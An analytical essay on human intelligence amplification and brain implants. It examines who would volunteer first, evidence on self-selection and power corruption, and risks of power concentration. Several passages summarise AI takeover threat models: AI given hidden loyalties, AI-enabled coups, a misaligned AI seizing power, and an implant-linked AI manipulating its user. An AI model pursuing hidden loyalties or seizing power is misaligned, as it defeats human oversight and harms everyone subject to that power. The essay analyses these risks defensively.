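In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, considers who would use human intelligence amplification (HIA) to gain perhaps 30 or 50 IQ points. He writes that because there are several reasons to be cautious about such a technology, the people who use it anyway may tend to ignore reasons for caution. He calls such people transgressive. Those who enhance themselves might be "especially non-humble, anti-consensus, reckless, overly technooptimistic, selfish, or overconfident". He worries that they would do more harm in general, and in particular that nobody could talk them out of building an AI that he expects to kill everyone.

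He offers this only as a possibility. The essay lists every reason he could think of why amplification might make an AI catastrophe more likely, and he warns that many of them, as stated, don't match his own beliefs. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argues that amplification would probably make a catastrophe less likely. But that argument depends on wide access, and for a while only the first cohort would have access. He says that if only a few people can use an empowering technology, a minority who reject society's moral rules might capture it.

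Benson-Tilsen expects the first strong enhancement to come from selecting or editing embryos, in which case the parents would ignore the warnings but their child would get the abilities. His argument applies more directly to implants, because the person who ignored the warnings would also get the abilities.

People who accept an enhancement despite the warnings almost certainly care less about those warnings than people who decline. But it doesn't follow that they care less about other people. Mountaineers, for example, ignore a lot of sensible advice, but they aren't generally thought to be especially dishonest.

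The first step also depends on how strong the objections are at the time. When the British engineer Kevin Warwick had a radio chip put in his arm in 1998, it made him famous. Twenty years later, several thousand Swedes had chips in their hands and used them to open office doors and carry train tickets. Fairly ordinary people would get an approved implant that half their colleagues already had, but not one that most doctors condemned. A ban might therefore reduce the number of early users but make them more willing to break rules on average.

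### Volunteers for a mock prison

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues at Stanford University advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life". They chose the 24 applicants who seemed most stable and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. They had planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become cruel. Zimbardo concluded that a bad situation can make good people do terrible things. Critics replied that the researchers had more or less invited the cruelty.

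In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, later published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland studied who answers an advertisement like Zimbardo's. In 2004 they placed almost the same advertisement in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering $70 a day, which was Zimbardo's $15 adjusted for inflation. Other newspapers carried an identical advertisement without the words "of prison life". Everyone who applied filled in personality questionnaires, but no mock prison was ever run.

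The 30 men who volunteered for the study of prison life scored higher than the 61 in the other group on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance (support for some groups ruling over others) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people and treat them as tools). They scored lower on empathy and altruism. These differences appeared even though both groups had already passed a screen that removed 48 applicants, mainly for a history of mental illness, crime, or repeated fighting or stealing, in themselves or their families. The screen relied on applicants' own answers.

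The differences were modest. The largest, in aggression, was about two-thirds of a point per question on a five-point scale, and the prison volunteers mostly scored near the middle of the scale. A statistical model using all seven traits correctly classified which advertisement a man had answered 80% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing "the ordinary study" every time. It correctly identified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers.

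The differences between the two groups of real applicants were probably genuine, rather than the result of some applicants trying to look tough enough for a prison. Carnahan and McFarland tested this by asking about 150 other students to imagine applying to one study or the other and answer accordingly. The two sets of answers didn't differ on any of the seven traits.

The study can't show that these men would have behaved worse as guards, because none of them became guards. It also had a small sample, 30 volunteers from one region, and nobody seems to have repeated it. After Zimbardo and a colleague criticised it in print, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that anyone who uses the prison experiment as a model of how situations work has to consider who chose to enter the situation and who picked them.

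Three words changed who applied, which seems directly relevant to enhancement. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024), in *Recruitment strategies bias sampling and shape replicability*, argue that a recruitment notice is an attempt at persuasion, and that different messages persuade different people. "Help us test a memory implant" and "Be the first to leave ordinary humans behind" could describe the same trial, but I would expect them to attract very different people.

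### Cheats in Bangalore, honest officials in Copenhagen

A mock prison gives people an unusual kind of power. Two larger studies looked at government jobs, which give ordinary people real power over others, and found opposite results.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, studied 669 final-year students in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and got more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied. But honest totals should average around 147, with only about 1% reaching 173 or more, and 34% of the students reported totals that high.

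In an earlier version of the paper, Hanna and Wang report that students who apparently cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who kept more of a small sum for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also keener on government jobs. To check whether the dice task reflected real behaviour at work, the researchers gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets as payment. Inspectors had been recording the nurses' attendance on surprise visits. Nurses with above-average dice totals were 7.1% more likely to be absent while still collecting their pay. These effects are small but point in the same direction.

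Cleverer students were neither more nor less honest. India picks officials largely by examination, and Hanna and Wang had wondered whether this might favour the corrupt, since a very able person who turns down a good private salary may be hoping for bribes. They found no sign of that, but harder examinations wouldn't produce more honest officials either. Likewise, a company that chose the most brilliant applicants for an implant shouldn't expect them to be more trustworthy.

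Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, ran a similar experiment with 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, the students thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen and then reported their guess, earning money if it matched. An honest student would be right about one time in six, or about 7 times in 40. A student who claimed 20 correct guesses had probably cheated in about 16 rounds, a cheat rate of 40%, and been right by luck in four of the other 24.

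Barfort and colleagues found that students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for other students. So the more honest students were more likely to want government jobs. About three in ten of the invited students finished the survey, so the sample was also self-selected.

Opportunity and pay probably explain much of the contrast. An Indian official's salary depends little on ability, but bribes can add to it, so the job is worth more to a dishonest person than to an honest one. Danish officials rarely take bribes (though a scandal over gifts from an IT company led to more than ten convictions), and they earn less than they could in a bank or law firm, so a Dane who mainly wants money goes elsewhere. The Danish students who cared most about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service, while those who gave more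 to charity cheated less and were more interested. When the researchers asked the students to choose between jobs at different salaries, higher government pay attracted more of the dishonest ones.

India and Denmark differ in many other ways, and both studies measured what students wanted before they had a job. A study of 60 Indonesian students found no relationship between how corruptly they behaved in a game and whether they wanted to work for the government. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the same implant could attract different people depending on the terms. If a company sold it privately and buyers could use it in business without telling anyone, people willing to exploit others would have the most to gain. If the first users had to publish their results, accept monitoring and give up careers in which they could profit from the advantage, many such people would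 lose interest. Paying users generously might bring some of them back, but paying nothing would favour the rich.

Power can also attract able people. In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish politicians with the rest of the population, using the army's assessments of men called up at about 18. These included a test of cognitive ability and an interview in which a psychologist judged how well each man would lead. Politicians scored higher than average on both, and higher than their own brothers, so family background can't be the whole explanation. This is encouraging about their competence, but the army didn't assess honesty. Parties also chose the candidates, so the politicians hadn't simply selected themselves.

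### People who volunteer for risk

Healthy people already take medical risks in early drug trials, whether to benefit strangers or for cash. In *Sensation seeking amongst healthy volunteers participating in phase I clinical trials* (1995), Magí Farré and colleagues in Barcelona found that these volunteers scored higher than comparable people on sensation seeking, the desire for new and intense experiences. But most volunteers say they join mainly for the money, and sensation seeking is different from wanting power.

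Some risks attract altruistic people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, tens of thousands of people told the campaign group 1Day Sooner that they were willing to let researchers infect them to test vaccines. Abigail Marsh and colleagues surveyed nearly two thousand of them and found them more altruistic than a comparison group. Volunteering was dangerous and gave them a chance to help, but no lasting advantage over other people. The first person to test an enhancement might have similar motives if nobody knew whether it worked. Later volunteers would know that it did, and their motives would probably be more mixed.

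The evidence on cognitive enhancement is less comforting. Larissa Maier and colleagues, in *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Individuals* (2015), compared 25 healthy Swiss people who regularly took methylphenidate (Ritalin) to think better, without a medical need, with 39 similar people who had never used stimulants. The users were more impulsive and more Machiavellian, had less insight into other people's feelings and were less generous in games with money. They were also better at strategic thinking. This is roughly the combination of traits Benson-Tilsen describes.

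But 25 people is a tiny sample, and the result may reflect willingness to break rules more than interest in enhancement. To use a prescription drug this way, people have to get it from a friend, a dealer or a misled doctor, so the sample leaves out anyone who won't do that. A clinic that offered a legal implant wouldn't filter its customers in the same way. In a German survey of more than 6,000 employees, Sebastian Sattler and Reinhard Schunck (2016) linked such drug use to being less conscientious and more anxious. That seems to fit people struggling to keep up better than people seeking power.

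Studies of more futuristic technology have mostly asked whether people approve of it. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people with more Machiavellian attitudes were more likely to approve of mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind onto a computer. But approving of a procedure in a questionnaire is easy, and far fewer people would undergo it.

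### Phil Kennedy and other self-implanters

A few people have put themselves forward. In 2002 Warwick had a surgeon connect an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm so that he could control a robotic hand. His wife had simpler electrodes put in her arm, and the couple exchanged signals between their nervous systems. In 2013 the American programmer Tim Cannon had a device the size of a pack of cards sewn into his forearm to record his temperature. No doctor would do the operation, so a body-modification artist did it without anaesthetic. Hobbyists like Cannon call themselves grinders, and many of them publish their designs for anyone to copy, which suggests they aren't seeking an advantage over everyone else. There don't seem to be good data on their personalities.

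Phil Kennedy, the neurologist who had his own electrodes implanted in Belize, is the most extreme case, because they went into his brain. Kennedy, who worked in Georgia, had designed the electrodes so that brain cells would grow into them and help keep them in place. In the late 1990s a paralysed patient, Johnny Ray, used one to move a cursor. Kennedy then wanted to decode speech, but this was hard with people who couldn't speak, because he never knew exactly what they were trying to say or when. By 2014 American regulators no longer let him implant the electrodes in new patients, and his money was running out. He could speak, so he decided to test them on himself.

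In June 2014, when he was in his mid-sixties, Kennedy paid the surgeon in Belize about $25,000 to implant electrodes in his brain. The operation took more than eleven hours. Daniel Engber's profile in Wired, *The Neurologist Who Hacked His Brain* (2016), reports that Kennedy woke up unable to speak properly because his brain had swollen. He recovered, and flew back a few months later for a second operation to add the electronics. At home, he recorded his own brain cells while he said sounds and short phrases, aloud and then silently. But the wound over the implant wouldn't close, and in January 2015, after less than three months of recordings, surgeons in Georgia had to take the electronics out, leaving parts of the electrodes in his brain.

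Kennedy fits half of Benson-Tilsen's description. He was reckless and very confident in his own judgement, and he went abroad to avoid the rules at home. But he wasn't obviously selfish. The implant recorded signals and gave him no new ability, and he took the risk to save decades of work on helping paralysed people talk. He presented his recordings to other scientists the following year.

The traits in the list call for different precautions. A reckless but well-meaning person might listen to a colleague with a veto, or at least to a surgeon who refused to operate. A careful, patient person who wanted to dominate others would pass most checks for recklessness, and might let somebody else try the first version.

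### How much difference would a weak tendency make?

Suppose the desire to dominate other people correlates only weakly with wanting an implant, at 0.2 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). Knowing how domineering someone is would barely help you predict whether they would volunteer. But if only the very keenest people were accepted, they would be more domineering on average than a larger group of volunteers.

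If both traits follow a bell curve and vary together in the simplest way (a bivariate normal distribution), the keenest 1 in 1,000 people average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in keenness. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.2 puts their average on the domineering scale 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which is as far above average as an IQ of 110.

The share of extremely domineering people changes much more than the average does. In the general population, 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above average in how domineering they are, which is as rare as an IQ over 130. Among the keenest 1 in 1,000, that threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the group's average, and the group varies almost as much as everyone else, so about 9% exceed it. A first cohort of a thousand would include about 88 extremely domineering people, compared with 23 if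 they were chosen from everyone by lottery.

The table gives the share of very domineering people for other correlations. The last column shows that share if 20% of people are willing and a lottery chooses among them. About 20% of Americans told Pew they would want a brain chip.

| Correlation with keenness | Keenest 1 in 1,000 | Lottery among the keenest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
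| 0.1 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 6% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for brain implants, but 0.2 is a reasonable guess at its size. In the Danish study, students whose preference for public service was one standard deviation stronger had cheat rates 4 to 8 percentage points lower. Cheat rates had a standard deviation of 39 points, so the correlation between preferring public service and cheating was between about −0.1 and −0.2. If enhancement also attracted more honest people, a cohort of a thousand might include only three extreme cases. Whether the number is nearer 3 or 88 depends mostly on the direction of the effect, which the evidence doesn't settle.

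The normal curve is also least reliable far from the middle, where this calculation uses it. Among the very keenest people, the link with dominance could get stronger, or it could disappear if they are keen for some other reason, such as fear of dementia. Doctors and companies would turn away some volunteers. Many head teachers and surgeons are probably more domineering than 98% of people, and that doesn't make them tyrants.

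But counting individuals may understate the problem. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports Carnahan and McFarland's suggestion that people with similar characters end up in the same situations and then weaken each other's restraint. Benson-Tilsen has a similar worry that a large early cohort might form a close community whose members were slower to notice one another's faults. In a group of a thousand, 88 domineering people would presumably find each other, and the rest of the group might admire them.

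Choosing at random among everyone willing looks like a fairly simple precaution. At a correlation of 0.2, it would remove nearly three-quarters of the excess of very domineering people, as the lottery column shows. It would work better if the organisers made it easy to apply, because a long queue, a high price or a trip to Belize discourages mildly interested people first.

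## Would going first give a few people lasting power?

A thousand people could become much cleverer than everyone else without ever ruling anyone. Some writers on technology worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. For enhancement to lead there, five things would have to be true:

1. The enhancement gives its users a large advantage over everyone else, including people who use AI without an implant.
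2. Their lead lasts long enough for them to secure a position that others can't take away.
3. The first cohort is small, and its members are alike enough to act together.
4. They can turn their advantage into control over other people.
5. Courts, elections, rival companies and other existing checks fail to stop them.

These premises aren't independent. People who could outthink everyone else would also be better at keeping their lead and getting round the law, so a large enough advantage would make the rest of the argument more likely. However, the large advantage is the argument's weakest premise, at least for implants. The claim that the cohort would act together is weak too, but the danger doesn't depend on it, because one person who already ran a government or a large AI company might be enough.

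### What would an implant add to a screen?

Anyone with an internet connection can already ask a very capable AI to write software or draft a legal argument. Enhanced people would have to outperform people who use AI this way. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav argues that someone at a keyboard can probably do everything on a computer that someone with an implant could do, only more slowly. Niplav was considering whether implants would help people supervise AI, and concludes that they offer only a constant-factor gain. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising, the benefit disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

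A constant factor could still matter when people compete. Suppose a lawyer and an AI take an hour to prepare a document. The lawyer spends ten minutes typing and reading, thinks for twenty, and waits thirty for the AI. If an implant eliminated the typing and reading, the job would take 50 minutes, and the lawyer could do 20% more work. If the AI then became ten times faster, the job would take 33 minutes without the implant and 23 with it, so the implant would let the lawyer do 43% more work.

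Faster AI would therefore make a fast connection more valuable, but only up to a point. By then, 20 of the lawyer's 23 minutes would be thinking time, and the client might do better without a lawyer. As niplav points out, once AI surpasses people at most of the skills a task needs, the human becomes the bottleneck, and a team of humans and AI may lose to an AI working alone.

Power would then lie mostly with whoever controlled the AI and the computers it ran on. Suppose an implant let one person do the work of ten skilled workers. An executive with no implant, whose data centres could run 100,000 copies of an AI as good as one skilled worker, would command as much labour as 10,000 people with implants. If their implants depended on that AI, the executive could also cut off their access to it.

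The screen objection is less convincing at the far end of the scale of merging, where the coupling improves judgement. A merged person who understood a subject they had never studied might notice that an AI's advice was wrong, while a person at a screen might not know what to ask. An implant would also help where people can't consult a screen, such as in a tense negotiation, though an earpiece could do some of that. But no existing device improves a healthy person's judgement. Until one does, the objection seems strong enough to defeat the argument for anyone who doesn't already have a lot of power.

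### How long would the lead have to last?

Surgery might take more than twenty years to reach most of humanity, but the first users' lead could stop mattering much sooner, once capable rivals such as opposing politicians, investigative journalists and other governments catch up. The lead is dangerous if the first users can entrench themselves before then.

People who already hold office can secure lasting power quickly. Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later parliament gave his government the power to make laws without it. Hugo Chávez took office in Venezuela in February 1999, and voters approved his new constitution that December. Both men had spent more than a decade working to reach office. An enhanced outsider would probably need years too, but an enhanced head of government might need only months.

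Whether going first gives lasting power depends heavily on the device, as two invented timelines show. In one, a company sells a headset that greatly improves its users' thinking. A thousand people have it at launch, 100,000 a year later and ten million after three years. An ambitious early user goes into politics at once and wins a seat in parliament in the third year. By the time this user becomes a minister in the seventh year, their opponents have been wearing the same headset for years.

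In the other scenario, the enhancement requires surgery. A thousand people have it at launch, and the number doubles every year. After four years, companies run by early users dominate several industries. After six, they are paying for political campaigns, and after eight, their allies run the agency that licenses implants. The agency then stops approving new patients, citing safety, which leaves the number of people with implants at about 256,000.

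The people in the second timeline need to stay ahead of everyone else only until they can decide who gets the next implant. Slow, expensive surgery gives them more time to reach that point, and a regulator can stop surgery more easily than it can recall ten million headsets.

Embryo selection, which many writers on enhancement expect to come first, would give everyone else far more warning. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), estimates that it will take 15 to 30 years to develop on a large scale and that the children would then need about 20 more to grow up. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, an essay in favour of enhancement, expects uptake to be gradual and easy to see. Older versions would spread while newer ones improved, so people would form a continuum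 rather than two castes. Implants might produce a continuum too, if old models sold cheaply, but there would be no wait for a child to grow up, because the patient could be an adult who already holds power, such as a government minister.

### Would the first cohort act as one?

The close community that Benson-Tilsen imagines in *HIA and X-risk part 2* might overlook its members' faults. If they shared the same ideas, they would also tend to make the same mistakes, and everyone else might trust them too much. For example, he suggests they could end up concentrated in AI research and wrongly persuade society to let them pursue it, even if none of them were plotting anything. He lists this as a possible objection to enhancement, not as a prediction.

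Requiring several people to approve a decision can add little protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a dangerous project needs approval from three reviewers, each of whom has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. People whose implants ran the same AI model might have nearly the same blind spots, even if they had disagreed about everything before the operation.

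But similar people aren't necessarily allies. Ambitious people tend to clash because they all want to be in charge, and the first users might work for rival companies or armies. One commenter on the essay in favour of enhancement wouldn't mind if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, but thinks 10% would be a bit high. In the earlier example of a cohort chosen for keenness, about 9% were extremely domineering. That is much milder than being a psychopath, but 9% is enough to make relying on the other 91% to keep them in check a little uncomfortable.

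Competition among the first enhanced people might not protect everyone else. Medieval barons checked each other's power, but this did little for the peasants whose fields they burned. Competition would protect other people only if the enhanced needed their votes, work or business.

### Turning cleverness into control

Countries aren't generally run by their cleverest citizens. A ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the defence minister and several other senior officials tried to take over the Soviet Union. The special forces they were counting on didn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Cleverer plotters would have made fewer mistakes, such as failing to arrest Boris Yeltsin, but they would still have needed troops who were willing to attack a crowd.

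AI could remove that need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes three ways it might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Somebody at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which would stay in place as governments and armies adopted them. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others caught up.

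These scenarios depend on control of AI, which a president or chief executive could have without an implant. That makes it less likely that ordinary early users, such as a few hundred wealthy customers, could use an implant to gain control over a country. The head of an AI company with an implant is a greater worry, because that person would already control the data centres.

An implant might help such a person by reducing the number of aides they needed, any of whom could refuse or talk to a journalist. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it. If the AI is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from theirs, it could take the power for itself. An implant might help here too, since a leader with a fast connection to the AI could perhaps supervise it more closely.

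But a connection that writes to the brain could let the AI control the leader. People have had a lot of practice at resisting manipulation through speech, as niplav notes, but the brain doesn't seem to have evolved any defence against direct manipulation of its neurons. A merged dictator might carry out an AI's plans while believing they were his own.

### Courts, auditors and rivals

Benson-Tilsen's list of objections, many of which he doesn't accept as stated, also includes the concern that society might regulate extremely intelligent people less well than everyone else, because its methods developed for people within the normal range of intelligence. Others might struggle to understand what such people were doing, to tell when they were lying or overconfident, and to enforce punishments against them.

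But many checks don't depend on the checker being equally clever. An auditor can notice that money is missing without knowing how to steal it, and term limits apply to officials however intelligent they are. Enhanced people would still have to sleep, and the police could still arrest them. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, through trickery or by joining forces with others.

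Judges, auditors and journalists could also use AI to help investigate people with implants. If AI on a screen is so capable that implants add little, it should be good enough for this work. This wouldn't work if the people with implants controlled the AI. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that several independent institutions share access to the most powerful systems, and that developers have their systems audited for hidden loyalties. Both precautions would be useful even if no one merges with AI.

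In some countries the existing checks can't stop even people of ordinary ability from seizing power. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers overthrew the governments of Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Where courts and elections work well, enhanced people would have a better chance of gaining power if they stayed within the law. They could build companies that outcompete others, pay for campaigns and give ministers excellent advice. A court might find nothing illegal at any stage, even though the power they gained could be hard to take away.

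### Rulers who implant their subjects

The first people with implants could also be the victims of concentrated power. Rafferty (2021) argues that a dictator could use brain-computer interfaces to control other people. Devices that read the brain might expose opponents who hide their views, including officials in the ruling party. Devices that write to the brain might punish disloyal thoughts with pain, or prevent people from feeling angry with the state. Rebellions and insider plots would then no longer threaten the regime, and nuclear weapons would deter foreign invaders.

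Rafferty mainly argues that this would slowly change the balance between free and unfree countries. Democracies sometimes collapse, and dictatorships sometimes become democracies. If implants made dictatorships permanent, democracies could still collapse, but no dictatorship could become a democracy.

Some invented rates show how strong this effect could be. If 1% of democracies collapse each year and 2% of dictatorships become democratic, two-thirds of countries will be democracies in the long run. But if no dictatorship ever ends, half of today's democracies will be gone in about 70 years and 87% in 200. Even if 0.1% of dictatorships became democratic each year instead, only about 9% of countries would be democracies in the long run.

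The argument is sound if the technology works as described, but that is a lot to assume. Rafferty claims that BCIs would detect dissent "without fail", whereas today's implants mostly detect attempts to move. Researchers can provoke emotions by stimulating the brain, but making someone loyal to a particular leader for years would be far harder.

Surgery would also slow a dictator down. At 400 operations per team each year, a country with 1,000 surgical teams would need 25 years to implant ten million people, which would give them time to object. But the dictator could start with the people most able to overthrow him. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally in the decades after the Second World War. Twenty-five teams could implant 10,000 senior officers and officials in a year.

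Rafferty considers several defences and finds none of them reliable. Countries could ban or stigmatise non-medical implants, but governments often abandon such protections in a crisis. Keeping the technology from dictators would be harder than keeping nuclear weapons from them, because implants don't need a scarce material like enriched uranium, and any government could buy a consumer device and copy it. An electromagnetic pulse could disable implants and free the people who had them, but it would probably also disable hospital equipment.

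### When would merging spread power?

Musk's hope that merging would stop a few organisations from monopolising AI could still come true, but only under fairly demanding conditions. The technology would have to reach the first users' rivals and critics before those users could restrict it, so it probably couldn't require brain surgery. People would need to be able to change supplier, and no company or government could have the power to alter millions of devices at once.

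Several independent organisations would also have to control the AI behind the implants and the hardware it ran on. Otherwise a billion merged people might depend on one company for part of their minds. People who didn't merge would need to keep their votes and legal rights, since many would probably refuse, judging by Pew's survey.

Merging wouldn't create any of these conditions. If several organisations controlled the most capable AI and made it available to everyone, they would spread a good deal of power, and people could use the AI on ordinary screens without an operation.

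### Are enhanced people safer than AI?

Some people would prefer enhancement to building AI that acts on its own, even if enhancement concentrated power. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses brain implants among other ways of making people far more intelligent. It argues that if superintelligent humans came before human-level AI, they would avoid the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the aims people intend.

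Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, make a more careful case for enhancing people in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to shut down the race to build it, and enhanced researchers to then spend years or decades on the alignment problem. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might be able to recognise when their own theories were wrong, and would have the same kind of brain and emotions as the rest of us. They accept that it's reasonable to worry about a power grab, but consider the problem manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

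The first people chosen by wealth, or by armies or companies, would be almost the opposite of those these conditions describe. So the argument that enhanced people are the safer option depends on somebody choosing them well, and it gives little support to letting anyone who wants an implant go first.

Millidge thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Humans can be selfish, plan elaborate betrayals and become worse when they gain wealth or power. Developers can often pause an AI, read its reasoning, return it to an earlier version and run experiments on copies of it, but they can't do any of this with a person. They can also copy a well-behaved AI, whereas every enhanced human would be different. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10% of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over.

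*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, argues that people who resemble us will probably have values like ours, and that most humans strongly object to killing other humans. Enhanced people would also grow up in different families, schools and countries, so no single organisation would control them as a company controls its AI. But the essay's argument rests on more than the safety of people alive today. It says that if enhanced humans founded their own state and killed everyone else, this would be very bad, though "it would still be a human future". People who aren't enhanced might want a higher standard of safety.

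Millidge's comparison overstates how dangerous ordinary humans have usually been. Societies have been able to live with selfish and deceitful people for thousands of years, mainly because no individual was much more powerful than a large group of others. Stronger enhancement would weaken that protection, so his argument is more convincing against creating people with an IQ of 300, which he considers possible in principle, than against the modest improvements that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

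Both sides mostly discuss genetic enhancement. A person with an implant would be easier to monitor and restrain than a genetically enhanced person, because the implant records brain activity and somebody could turn it off. But the organisation able to do that would have the central control that the reply to Millidge says enhanced humans would escape.

A merged person would also be part AI, and connecting the AI to a human brain wouldn't guarantee that it shared the person's aims. If it didn't, niplav argues, it would have a reason to remove the human's influence over its actions. Its developers could restore an earlier version of the software, but they couldn't undo what the brain had since learned from it.

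## Would a trustworthy person stay trustworthy after merging?

The case for enhancing people before building superhuman AI depends on choosing good people who then stay good. Nobody has merged with an AI, so the closest evidence comes from what power does to people and what existing brain devices do to patients. Neither gives much reason to think that most decent people would become tyrants. But a good record would probably be weaker evidence about someone after a large enhancement than before it, and other people might notice a change before the enhanced person did.

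### What trust requires

A sports club's treasurer might steal its savings. Even an honest treasurer might invest all the money in a friend's failing restaurant, and even an honest, sensible one might hand it to a blackmailer. Since no treasurer is perfect, the members also need to see the accounts and be able to replace the treasurer.

Trusting an enhanced person would require the same four things: good intentions, sound judgement, freedom from outside control, and other people's ability to notice and correct failures. An enhancement could damage any of these. It might change what the person wants or push them into decisions they can't judge well. It might leave them dependent on the device's maker, or make their work so hard to follow that nobody could check it.

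Evidence from before the enhancement may not predict how someone will behave after these changes. A bookkeeper who has kept honest accounts for thirty years may be honest on principle, but she may also fear the auditors or never have thought of a scheme that would work. Her record would look the same in each case. If an implant made her far cleverer than the auditors, principle would be the only one of these reasons left for her to stay honest.

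A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong essay, suggests looking for people who kept difficult promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward. Such a record is more informative than others because it rules out some selfish reasons for keeping a promise, but it can't show what the person would do if the device changed their motives.

### Business students with imaginary workers

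In 1972 the American psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers they couldn't see. Half the students could raise or cut pay and transfer people, while the others could only persuade. The workers didn't exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so every supervisor got the same results.

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. This is less damning than it sounds, because the other students could use only persuasion. More worryingly, the students with powers rated the workers lower and were less likely to think that the workers had their own reasons for working hard. Only 35% wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the students without powers. Someone who can order people to cooperate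 may never learn that they would have cooperated anyway.

MacLellan repeated the study for his undergraduate thesis and got a different result. Participants with powers used them in only one of 16 attempts, and their ratings of the workers didn't clearly differ from those of participants without powers. He suggests that blatant use of power has become less acceptable, but his very small sample can't establish that. Kipnis's finding about ratings has more support. *Whyʼs My Boss Always Holding Me Down?* (Georgesen and Harris, 1998) combined the existing studies and found that people with more power judged others more harshly and themselves more kindly. An enhanced person who misjudged people this way would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

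### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

The psychologist Dacher Keltner and his colleagues proposed in 2003 that power makes people notice rewards and act on their impulses, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) tested this idea using 432 papers with nearly 270,000 participants, and found good support for it. Power seems to affect behaviour mainly by changing how people feel, and less by changing how they think, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). But becoming bolder isn't the same as becoming corrupt, since a bold person might take a bribe or report a colleague who took one.

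If power mostly removes restraint, its effect should depend on what the person already wanted. MacLellan describes a 2001 experiment in which students divided work between themselves and absent people. Students who treated relationships as exchanges gave more of the work to the others, while those who felt responsible for other people took more of it themselves.

Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one. In their laboratory experiment, students could each take up to ten points from a shared pool, and every point improved their own chance of winning $100. Among students the researchers had prompted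 to feel powerful, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

This is encouraging, since it suggests that choosing good people would help, and might help even more once they had power. However, DeCelles and her colleagues used a writing exercise to make students feel powerful, and such exercises have a poor record. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked people to recall having power and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. They were more likely than others to draw it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, as if they had forgotten the other person's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large attempt to repeat this failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of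 Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found no clear effect either. In the first two studies of *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, similar exercises didn't even make people feel noticeably more powerful.

Even if the exercises worked, remembering power for five minutes would be a poor model of having it for years. Feeling powerful and being powerful may also have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), who combined 154 Chinese and international papers, found that feeling powerful reduced restraint, but that holding power also directly increased restraint. This may be because people with real authority have more to lose.

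The kind of power matters too. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) reports three studies of people at work in Poland and the United States. People with more power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while those with more control over their own lives tended to be less so. An implant that helped someone finish their own work faster might then be fairly harmless, even if the same implant would be dangerous in someone who commanded thousands of people. But the studies didn't assign people to jobs, so aggressive people may have been more likely to get powerful ones.

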